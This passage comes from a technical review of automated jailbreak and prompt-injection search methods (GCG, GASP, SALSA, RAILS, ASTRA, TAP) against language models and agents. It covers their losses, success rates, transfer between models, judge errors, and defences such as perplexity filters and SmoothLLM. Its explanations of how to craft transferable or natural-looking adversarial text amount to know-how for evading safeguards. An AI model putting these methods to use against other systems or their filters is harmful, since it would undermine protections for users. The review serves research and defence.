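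With up to ten tries per request, GASP succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-4o and 59% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025. The attack on GPT-4o took 1,723 queries in total and cost $2.31. According to its pseudocode, GASP still runs the same short search for every new request, so even its one-try results may depend on several queries.

SALSA doesn't query the target during training. Rajput and Subramanyam collected 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found with white-box access to three small open-weight models. They used these suffixes to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each suffix into a vector and learns to rebuild the suffix from it. Feeding the trained network random vectors produces new suffixes. Generating 100 takes 0.04 seconds, compared with about six minutes for a GCG run. The attacker still has to send all 100 to the target.

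A request counts as a success if gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI, flags at least one of the 100 replies. SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 45% of those to GPT-4o, and 100% of those to three newer open-weight models, the largest being Olmo 3.1 32B. A single suffix rarely succeeds, though. The table shows the success rate on Llama 2 13B for different numbers of suffixes, next to the rate expected if each suffix independently had a 5% chance of success.

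| Suffixes per request | Measured success rate | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

Nearly all of the 96% therefore comes from the number of tries. As with RAILS, a test with 100 random suffixes would show how much the method adds. Rajput and Subramanyam instead compared the generator with 100 suffixes drawn directly from the training set. On GPT-4o, these suffixes succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 45% for the generator. With only 100 requests, the difference is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

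### When the judge is wrong

An attack that depends on a judge is limited by the accuracy of the judge's grades. Chao and colleagues compared six judges' grades of 100 replies, about half of which were jailbreaks, with the majority vote of three experts.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies passed as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
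| Refusal phrases, as in GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

PAIR uses Llama Guard as its judge because it rarely labels a harmless reply a jailbreak and anyone can run it. But it misses nearly half of real jailbreaks, so a search has to succeed about twice on average before the judge detects a success. After each miss, the attacker model receives a failing score for a working prompt and may abandon a good approach.

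False alarms are worse for the published figures, because the search stops at the first one and records a success. If Llama Guard had a 7% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply as harmful, 90 harmless replies would almost certainly include a false alarm. But PAIR's success rate on Claude 2.1 was 0%, after up to 90 replies to each of 100 requests. Llama Guard must therefore be very reliable on plain refusals, and its false alarms probably come from ambiguous replies, such as those that agree to help but say nothing useful. A search tends to produce more of these as the replies move away from plain refusals.

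GASP's results suggest that a search can also learn to exploit its judge. GASPEval, the judge that guides the search, asks a language model 21 questions about each reply. Basani and Zhang also used it to measure success, alongside a check for refusal phrases and StrongREJECT, an independent judge. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, from 2024:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | StrongREJECT | GASPEval |
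|---|---|---|---|
| GASP, one try | 0% | 9% | 6% |
| GASP, ten tries | 1% | 34% | 71% |
| PAIR | 8% | 12% | 9% |
| TAP | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 54% | 62% |

GASPEval and StrongREJECT give roughly similar success rates for GASP with one try, but with ten tries GASPEval's rate is twice as high. The same happens on Llama 2 7B (64% and 31%) and Llama 3.1 8B (68% and 31%), but not on the two easier models, where both judges give high rates. When Basani and Zhang used StrongREJECT to guide the search instead, the attack succeeded less often, which they attribute to StrongREJECT missing subtle jailbreaks. Another possible explanation is that GASP had found replies that GASPEval wrongly scores as harmful. Human labels for the replies on which the judges disagree would help settle the question.

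A judge can distort a comparison even when it plays no part in the search. Rajput and Subramanyam tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Weak-to-Strong had a success rate of 28% according to gpt-oss-safeguard and 65% according to HarmBench's classifier, while SALSA had 85% and 97%, so SALSA's lead was 57 points with the first judge and 32 with the second. Rajput and Subramanyam also asked four researchers to rate 40 replies that their automatic judge had already marked as successes, half from SALSA and half from an older suffix generator, AmpleGCG-Plus. Both attacks had a success rate of 100% on one of the targets, Mistral 7B. The researchers rated how well each reply addressed the request on a five-point scale, where 3 means that the reply leaves out key parts of the request or drifts off topic. SALSA's replies averaged 4.6 and AmpleGCG-Plus's averaged 3.6.

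## How much the gradient adds

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then chooses among the candidates by their exact loss. We can therefore measure how much the gradient adds by filling the shortlist with random tokens and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. Three teams have run this comparison or one close to it, and none found a clear advantage for the gradient.

### The same search with a random shortlist

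Pandya and colleagues ran the cleanest test. They took 50 prompts from a standard test set, each containing an instruction and some data. They planted a command in the data telling the model to print one fixed word, which was the target string, and added a 20-token suffix after the command. SecAlign and StruQ, two methods of training a model to ignore commands in its data, had been tested in the same way by their developers.

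Both versions of the search ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, starting from the same random suffix. The guided version drew its candidates from the 256 tokens with the best gradient estimates at each position, as GCG does, and the unguided version drew them from 256 random tokens. Pandya and colleagues subtracted the unguided version's lowest loss from the guided version's, so a negative difference means that the gradient helped. They averaged this difference over up to five starting suffixes for each prompt.

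In the paper, the mean difference went from 0.7 to −0.1 to −0.2 as the number of runs increased, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 8.4 to 3.5 to 2.5. The average loss curves of the two versions also stayed very close throughout the search.

In a single run, one version could beat the other by a wide margin. A loss lower by 8.4 makes the target string about 4,400 times as likely. But the unguided search was ahead about as often as the guided one, and averaging removed most of the gap. The starting suffix and the random draws affected the result far more than the gradient did. Pandya and colleagues conclude that anyone testing a defence should use several random starting suffixes, because a defence can withstand an attack that starts from one suffix and fail against an attack that starts from another.

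The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. With 50 prompts and a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.9 to 0.5. At −0.9, the end that favours the gradient, the gradient would make the target string about 2.5 times as likely, which could matter when a model is close to complying.

Nurlanov and colleagues compared success rates instead of losses. RAILS without its additions, which is a plain random local search, succeeded on 42% (± 4) of requests to Llama 2 7B, and GCG succeeded on 45% (± 5). The three-point gap is smaller than either margin. Both methods used 20-token suffixes and a budget of 250,000 evaluations each, but the comparison may not be exact. RAILS normally tests 1,024 candidates per step and GCG 512, so GCG took about twice as many steps if both kept their usual settings.

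The full version of RAILS reached 80% (± 2), mainly by choosing among saved candidates, which GCG could also do. A fair comparison would give both searches the same history and the same number of final tries. The paper's headline result, 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG, is even weaker evidence about what the gradient adds, because Nurlanov and colleagues took the GCG figure from earlier work.

### Random swaps against an agent

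The third comparison involves agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses AgentDojo, a simulation with four domains: office files and email (Workspace), banking, travel booking and the chat program Slack. In each domain, it pairs each of five ordinary user tasks with each of four malicious ones, for a total of 80 pairs. A prompt injection succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. A program checks the final state of the simulation, such as whether the agent sent a certain email, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's reading of a reply.

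Hofer and colleagues had to adapt GCG to agents. An agent acts by writing a tool call in a strict format, so using the call as the target would mean a long string that a single wrong token could break. They instead used a plain confirmation like "I will email the pancake recipe", which worked better in a smaller test. The planted text stated the attacker's goal in ordinary words, with 15 searched tokens before it and 15 after. The search included the tokenizer check described earlier and ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. The team ran four independent searches for each pair and tried each resulting text six times.

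The test of random swaps targeted Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and covered only the Slack and Workspace domains. The table gives approximate success rates for this test next to those from the RAILS comparison.

| Comparison | Swaps chosen by gradient | Random swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nurlanov and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 45% | 42% |
| Hofer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, average over all attempts | 25% | 33% |
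| Hofer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, at least one success in four attempts | 50% | 67% |

Random swaps did slightly better here, but chance could easily produce the difference. With 20 pairs in each domain, the last row amounts to about 20 and 27 pairs out of 40. Hofer and colleagues built their attack on Pandya and colleagues' code, so an error that weakened the gradient shortlist in one study could have weakened it in the other, although the RAILS comparison gave a similar result.

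Both searches at least doubled the average success rate of stating the attacker's goal with no added tokens. That baseline succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack and almost never in Workspace, or roughly 12% on average. The position of the tokens also affected success. In Workspace, gradient-guided GCG succeeded about 14% of the time with the 30 tokens split around the goal, 8% with all of them before it and 3% with all of them after it.

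### Comparisons that change more than the gradient

Hofer and colleagues' main result looks like much stronger evidence against using gradients. On Qwen3-4B, TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the planted text, succeeded 45.2% of the time in universal attacks, which use the same added text for many tasks. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time. For attacks fitted to a single task, the rates were 44.6% for TAP and 23.0% for GCG. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per single-task search on an Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG.

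But the two attacks differ in more than their use of gradients. GCG can change only 30 tokens around a fixed sentence, while TAP can rewrite the whole text in fluent English. TAP's attacker model, GPT-5, also reads the agent's replies and tool calls before each revision. When GPT-5-mini replaced it, the success rate of universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's. Neither version used a gradient, so a gradient-free attack can do much better or much worse than GCG, depending on which model writes the text.

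*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also compares GCG with a method that differs from it in more than the gradient. The experiments used small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on sequences from simple random processes. The method samples sequences from the transformer to estimate which hidden rules it has learned to expect, then searches for a prompt that would make it favour a chosen rule, without running the transformer again. It beat GCG on some tasks and matched or lost to it on others. This shows that an attacker can sometimes do without backward passes through the model, but not how much GCG gains from them.

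In their study of predicted gradients, Ciosek and colleagues tried one random suffix per request, without searching among candidates. On Qwen2.5 3B, these suffixes succeeded on 1% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, while GCG succeeded on 60%. The result shows that arbitrary gibberish isn't enough. The control is still missing, because this test doesn't show whether GCG's 60% came from the gradient or from choosing the best of many candidates at each of its 25 steps.

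They also tested attacks that adjust the token embeddings directly, moving a short distance along the gradient at each step without comparing candidates. On HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5 3B, a ten-step version succeeded 72.1% of the time with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. In GCG, using predicted gradients made no clear difference. The two attacks used separately trained predictors, so the comparison is loose. Still, gradient errors appear to harm an attack seriously when the gradient determines the whole step, but only a little when exact losses decide which swap to keep.

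### ASTRA and the gradient of attention

Pandya and colleagues also provide the best evidence in favour of gradients. After finding that the gradient of the usual loss added almost nothing, they designed an attack called ASTRA around a different loss.

ASTRA measures attention. Whenever a model predicts a token, each of its attention heads, of which a typical model has more than a thousand, gives every earlier token a weight between 0 and 1. The weights of each head add up to 1, and they control how much information the head takes from each token. If the attacker's command were the only text in the prompt, the model would simply follow it. ASTRA therefore looks for tokens that make the heads concentrate on the command and ignore everything else. The loss for one head is

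1 − (sum of the weights on the tokens of the planted command)

Suppose someone has planted a command to print a pancake recipe, and one attention head gives the command's tokens a total weight of 0.2. The loss for that head is 0.8. If a swap raises the weight to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.5, which counts as progress in the search even if the model's reply doesn't change.

Before the attack, Pandya and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly the probability of the target string responded to small changes in each head's attention. They ignored the least sensitive 75% of heads and weighted the rest by their sensitivity. This lowered the loss on the target string more than treating all heads equally or using only the first or last layer did.

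The attack has two phases. The first is a GCG-style search that minimises the attention loss, using the gradient of that loss to shortlist tokens. The second starts from the best suffix found in the first and runs an ordinary GCG search for the target string. In one set of runs, the first phase lasted 350 steps and the second lasted 150.

Pandya and colleagues compared this with 500 steps of plain GCG on 40 prompts. The targets were two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023), which SecAlign's developers had trained to resist prompt injection.

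| Searched tokens | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA did better than GCG in every row, and on Mistral it succeeded more often with 20 tokens than GCG did with 35. GCG still succeeded sometimes, and its success rate rose considerably with more tokens. Both attacks ran for the same number of steps, but ASTRA took about twice as long because it has to store and process the attention weights. GCG could have run for about 1,000 steps in that time.

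StruQ is a weaker defence. GCG alone succeeded on 28 of 40 prompts with the Mistral version and 23 of 40 with the Llama version. ASTRA then succeeded on 10 of the 12 remaining Mistral prompts and 8 of the 17 remaining Llama prompts. A second GCG run from a new starting suffix might also have succeeded on some of those prompts, because the results varied so much between starts.

ASTRA's success is consistent with the earlier comparison, because ASTRA changes the loss as well as the gradient. The attacker can calculate the attention loss of any candidate with a forward pass, so a search with random swaps could minimise it too, but Pandya and colleagues didn't test that. The improvement could come from the new loss, from the better starting point it gives the second phase, or from a gradient that predicts attention better than it predicts the probability of the target string.

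ASTRA does show that white-box access can be valuable even if GCG's gradient is not. An attacker with only score access can replace GCG with random search with little apparent loss, at least on these models, but can't read attention weights.

### Many candidates or few

There are two plausible explanations for the ties between guided and random search. Pandya and colleagues suspect that the loss for a target string is too irregular for the gradient at the current tokens to predict the effect of a swap, and Hofer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The other explanation is that the gradient finds better candidates, but GCG tests so many at each step that it would find a good one without the gradient.

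To illustrate the second explanation, suppose a random swap has a 1% chance of lowering the loss and a gradient-chosen swap has a 3% chance. If the n swaps in a batch are independent, the chance that at least one lowers the loss is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single swap.

| Candidates per step | Random swaps (p = 1%) | Guided swaps (p = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 16 | 15% | 39% |
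| 64 | 47% | 86% |
| 256 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 512 | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

A random batch of 512 candidate swaps contains about five helpful ones and a guided batch about 15, but the attack keeps only one swap per step. The gradient matters much more with batches of 16, where a random search would need about 6.7 steps on average to find an improvement and a guided search about 2.6.

This calculation counts improvements but ignores their size. The best of 15 helpful swaps will usually lower the loss more than the best of five. If the sizes of the improvements followed an exponential distribution, with many small and a few large, the best of 15 would be about 45% larger on average. If all sizes up to some maximum were equally likely, it would be 12.5% larger. A larger improvement isn't always better in the long run, because it may lead to a suffix that no single swap can improve.

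The calculation also keeps the probabilities of a helpful swap fixed, but they probably fall as the suffix improves. If they fell to 0.1% for random candidates and 0.3% for guided ones, a random batch of 512 would contain a helpful swap 40% of the time and a guided batch 79%. The guided search should then pull ahead in the later steps. But in Pandya and colleagues' experiment, the average loss curves stayed together for all 500 steps, so the gradient's real advantage on that task was probably well below threefold. Both explanations may be partly right.

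Repeating the experiment with 16 candidates per step would help to separate the two explanations. If the gradient can't predict the effect of a swap, the two searches should still tie, but if large batches have been hiding the gradient's advantage, the guided search should do better. The closest existing evidence compares PAL with RAL, both of which sent the target only 32 candidates per step. PAL, which used a proxy model's gradients, succeeded nearly twice as often on Llama 2 7B as RAL, which used random swaps. But PAL also discarded candidates with a high loss on the proxy and started from a suffix that already worked there, so the gradient may explain little of its lead.

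## Using an attack found on one model against another

An attacker who gets no scores from a commercial model can use transfer, which means searching on an open-weight model and sending the finished text to the commercial one. The attacker can run as many search queries as their own hardware allows, and may need to query the commercial model only once. The attack works only if the two models share the weakness found in the search.

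### The claim of 2023 and its reproduction

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reported in 2023 that attacks found with GCG could work on many models. The researchers searched for suffixes that worked on 25 harmful requests and two Vicuna models at once, and included two Guanaco models in the search for one suffix. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests to the commercial models of the time.

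| Suffix | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| From Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| From Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The developers suggested that the results for GPT-3.5 were high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a partial copy of ChatGPT. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Vicuna suffixes worked equally well on GPT-4.

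Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the searches with the same combinations of source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. Transfer to the open-weight models was inconsistent, and worst on those whose safety training used preferences (comparisons between better and worse replies). The suffixes did not raise the average success rate on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes also did not transfer reliably between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction.

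The attacks failed to transfer partly because the search did not always find a suffix that worked on the models used to optimise it. Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both Llama 2 models together, and two of them got no harmful replies from either model.

### Why some suffixes transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Earlier research had found a refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. If v is the refusal direction, a the activation for a request alone, and a′ the activation with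 the suffix added, then

push = a · v − a′ · v

For example, let v be (1, 0). If a suffix moves the activation from (4, 1) to (1, 3), the push away from refusal is 3, and the activation also moves 2 units perpendicular to v.

The team used GCG to generate 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models and tested them on requests they had not been optimised for. Suffixes with a stronger push succeeded more often on every model. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 on the other three. The sideways shift mattered less, raising the odds on two models and lowering them on the other two.

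The push also helped predict which suffixes would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 3B. Too few suffixes transferred in the opposite direction to show a clear pattern. Llama 3.2 was harder to jailbreak, so a suffix strong enough for it may have been more than strong enough for Qwen.

The push is more useful for explaining transfer than for building attacks, because measuring it requires the target's weights, which the attacker doesn't have. Even with the weights, the absolute gain was small. When Ball and colleagues added a reward for the push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2, the success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%.

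### One text, several tokenizers

If a suffix has to work on several source models at once, it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. GCG can combine only models that share a tokenizer, but a gradient-free search does not have this limit. RAILS-T, the transfer version of RAILS, minimises

L(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ(x)

where Lⱼ(x) is the loss on model j after that model's own tokenizer has split the text x. The weights wⱼ shift during the search towards models that the attack has not yet broken.

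Suppose two cooking assistants refuse to give pancake recipes. The suffix "lamp river seven green" has a loss of 0.5 on the first assistant and 6.0 on the second, while "menu quick seven spoon" has losses of 2.0 and 2.5. A search on the first assistant alone would keep the "lamp" suffix. With a weight of 0.5 on each assistant's loss, the combined loss is 3.25 for the "lamp" suffix and 2.25 for the "menu" suffix, so RAILS-T keeps the "menu" suffix.

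Nurlanov and colleagues compared RAILS-T with transferred GCG suffixes (GCG-T) and transferred TAP prompts (TAP-T). The TAP-T prompts came from a search on GPT-4 Turbo, while RAILS-T used only open-weight models.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T | 53.5% | 19.5% | 12.5% |
| TAP-T | 60.0% | – | 40.0% |
| RAILS-T | 82.9% | 22.0% | 51.2% |

These targets were old when the paper appeared in January 2026. Both OpenAI model versions date from November 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024.

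The comparison also favours RAILS-T because it could send up to 20 suffixes per request to the target, while Nurlanov and colleagues describe GCG as a single-shot baseline. With 20 independent tries, a success rate of 8.5% per try would give 83% overall. The tries are probably not independent, so the true rate per try may be higher, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better suffixes and how much from more tries.

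The RAILS-T row also combines results from two sets of source models.

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 + Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

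The set that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, less than GCG-T. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in the set raised the GPT-4 Turbo figure to 22.0% but lowered those for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. An attacker would have to know in advance which set suits the target, or try both.

Using more source models clearly helped on Gemini, where the best single source reached 31.7% and the best set of three reached 51.2%. Nurlanov and colleagues credit the mixture of tokenizers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Llama 2 with Qwen beat Llama 2 with Vicuna on all three targets, and Vicuna shares Llama 2's tokenizer while Qwen doesn't. But Qwen alone was also at least as good a source as Vicuna alone, so the gain may come from the model rather than its tokenizer.

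Shorter suffixes transferred better. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens succeeded most often on Llama 2, where the search took place, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens succeeded most often on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Nurlanov and colleagues think long suffixes overfit by exploiting details of the source model's attention or tokenizer that other models don't share. GCG's developers had seen something similar in one run, where transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, although the loss on the source models kept falling.

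A longer suffix may also make an attack less likely to succeed, because the target model has more trouble interpreting the prompt. In the paper that introduced GCG, joining three suffixes into one raised the success rate from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but lowered it from 29.1% to 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often replied with a request for clarification.

### Transfer to newer models

In their study of agents, Hofer and colleagues took single-task and universal GCG injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, all from 2025.

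| Target | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The injections kept much of their effect on a Qwen model almost 60 times the size of the source but lost nearly all of it on other companies' models. Differences in training and design therefore seem to matter more than size. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the gap in size as the reason an attack image optimised on a 7B model failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-5, the same requests succeeded 26% of the time with the attack and 24% without it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% without the attack to 20% with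 it. That experiment changed the company as well as the size, so its results can't separate the effect of size from that of training and design.

Searching directly on GPT-5 worked better. When GPT-5 was also the attacker model, TAP succeeded in 4.7% of attempts with universal injections and 4.5% with single-task ones. Over repeated attempts, the universal injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, and the single-task ones on about 14%. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the rates per attempt fell to 0.4% for universal injections and 2.8% for single-task ones.

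Access to the target's replies probably helped. The texts that worked on Qwen3-4B often claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task, and GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders. The texts that TAP found for GPT-5 looked like ordinary parts of a document or like a step the user's task required. Even with these texts, GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting. However, Hofer and colleagues searched for their GCG injections on a single small model, and they acknowledge that using several might improve transfer.

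Jailbreak studies report a wider range. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 98.3% of single tries on GPT-3.5, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated tries raised the Claude rate only to 2%. Xu and colleagues reached 82% on GPT-3.5 with a TAO-Attack suffix found on Vicuna, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. Success on GPT-3.5 therefore doesn't reliably predict success on other models. Published rates for GCG transfer to GPT-3.5 also vary from 34% to 98%, a much wider gap than the one between RAILS-T and GCG-T.

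*JailBound* (2026) reports much more transfer to recent models. Prompts optimised on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. Newer models were not always safer, since the rates were lower on the older GPT-4.1 (29.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2%) than on their successors. All these rates include any requests that would have succeeded without the optimisation. That share can be large, as the 24% for GPT-5 with no attack shows. Qwen3.5 9B, a later member of the source model's family, was among the most susceptible targets, which is in line with Hofer and colleagues' results.

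### Making the text more natural

Suffixes found by search usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to spot and may make them less effective on models other than the source model. Two methods search for more natural text that still transfers.

Moss (2024), in *Kov*, adds a second term to GCG's loss:

loss = −log P(target string) + λ × log-perplexity

Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the prompt, so it is low for predictable text, and λ sets its weight in the loss. Kov uses this loss in a tree search on Vicuna 7B, which explores several sequences of changes instead of only taking the best next change. It also sends ten queries to the target model during the search and favours branches whose replies OpenAI's moderation tool scores as more harmful. Kov therefore combines transfer with direct search, and it still needs gradients from Vicuna.

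Kov jailbroke GPT-3.5 on all five test requests, compared with four for GCG and three with no suffix. Kov failed on GPT-4. Its suffixes had an average log-perplexity of 12.9, compared with 14.3 for GCG's. At 12.9, a typical token has a probability of about 1 in 400,000, so Kov's suffixes were still far from natural text. Moss calls the study preliminary, and a difference of one request in five is too small to rank the methods.

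*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* starts from readable text. Its seed prompts combine pieces of attacks that people wrote for an online game. The attacker runs thousands of such combinations on Qwen2.5 7B and trains a small classifier to tell from the activations which ones succeed. The classifier's output gives each prompt an energy score, and prompts with lower energy tend to work more often. The search then repeats three steps:

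1. Pick a token at random and let BERT propose a replacement that fits the context.
2. Compute the energy of the old and new prompts.
3. Accept the replacement with a probability that depends on both the change in energy and how likely BERT finds each token.

If BERT assigns both tokens the same probability, the search always accepts a swap that lowers the energy, and it accepts one that raises the energy by 0.5 with probability e^−0.5, or about 61%. Accepting some swaps that raise the energy helps the search avoid getting stuck. The search needs no gradients from the language model, but it needs the source model's weights to read the activations.

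The optimised prompts had an average perplexity of 128, compared with 17,464 for GCG, because they started from seeds with a perplexity of 81. Much of their success also came from the seeds. Across five models from 2024, the seeds succeeded 44.6% of the time and the optimised prompts 49.6%. The search raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points on the source model but by an average of only 2.8 on the other four, and it did not raise the rate on GPT-4o-mini.

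### Transfer to new tasks on the same model

A suffix may also work on requests that were not used in the search. This is much more reliable than transfer between models, because the model stays the same. A suffix optimised with GCG on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests on Vicuna 7B and 84% on Llama 2 7B. The new requests need not resemble the old ones. Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one worked on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others.

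Activation-guided sampling also transferred better across tasks than across models. On two tasks that the classifier had never seen, the optimised prompts succeeded 36.6% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the seed prompts.

For agents, Hofer and colleagues optimised universal injections on 18 task pairs from three domains and kept a fourth, travel booking, for testing. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections lost little of their effect in the new domain, while GCG's lost more. On GPT-5, TAP's injections worked at least as well on new combinations of tasks within the three domains but never worked in travel booking. A universal search took about 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 with GCG, and an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask can reuse the resulting injection across many tasks instead of searching again for each one.

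## Filters and training against searched strings

Token search usually produces gibberish, which perplexity filters detect, because the loss on the target string doesn't reward grammar or sense. The search also fits the suffix to one exact sequence of tokens, so random perturbation and paraphrasing break it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, randomly changed characters in GCG suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters was enough to bring the success rate below 1%.

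### Perplexity filters

Perplexity, whose logarithm Kov added to its loss, is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. The calculation below uses invented probabilities for an ordinary phrase and a scrambled one.

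| Phrase | Token probabilities | Product | Average negative log | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mix flour and eggs | 0.01, 0.05, 0.4, 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 | 15 |
| flour eggs mix and | 0.001, 0.002, 0.0005, 0.01 | 10⁻¹¹ | 6.3 | 562 |

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one version that scores the whole prompt and another that scores it in windows of ten tokens. Windows help because a short scrambled phrase raises the perplexity of a long prompt only slightly. If the scrambled phrase above followed 60 ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole prompt would rise from 15 to about 19.

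On five open-weight models from 2023, both perplexity filters caught nearly every GCG prompt. But they also blocked 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter blocked 16% when Guanaco calculated the perplexity. Jain and colleagues call such error rates untenable and suggest passing flagged prompts to other checks instead of discarding them.

False alarms are hard to avoid because perplexity measures predictability, not meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" is 137, which rises to 237 when the meaning is reversed to "This film is bad" and to 1,045 when a typo makes it "This film is goodd".

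*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind tests that planted text in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini send out private data, such as a passport number. A filter set to allow only 1% false alarms caught 69% of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro by Beam Search, which looks for a suffix of random tokens, but none of those by TAP or Actor Critic, which produce readable text.

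### Random changes and a vote

SmoothLLM adds random typing errors to a prompt and takes a vote:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy, and have a judge decide which replies are jailbreaks.
3. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the other replies.

The changes affect the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins. The GCG prompts for Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the characters alters about 16, nine of them in the suffix.

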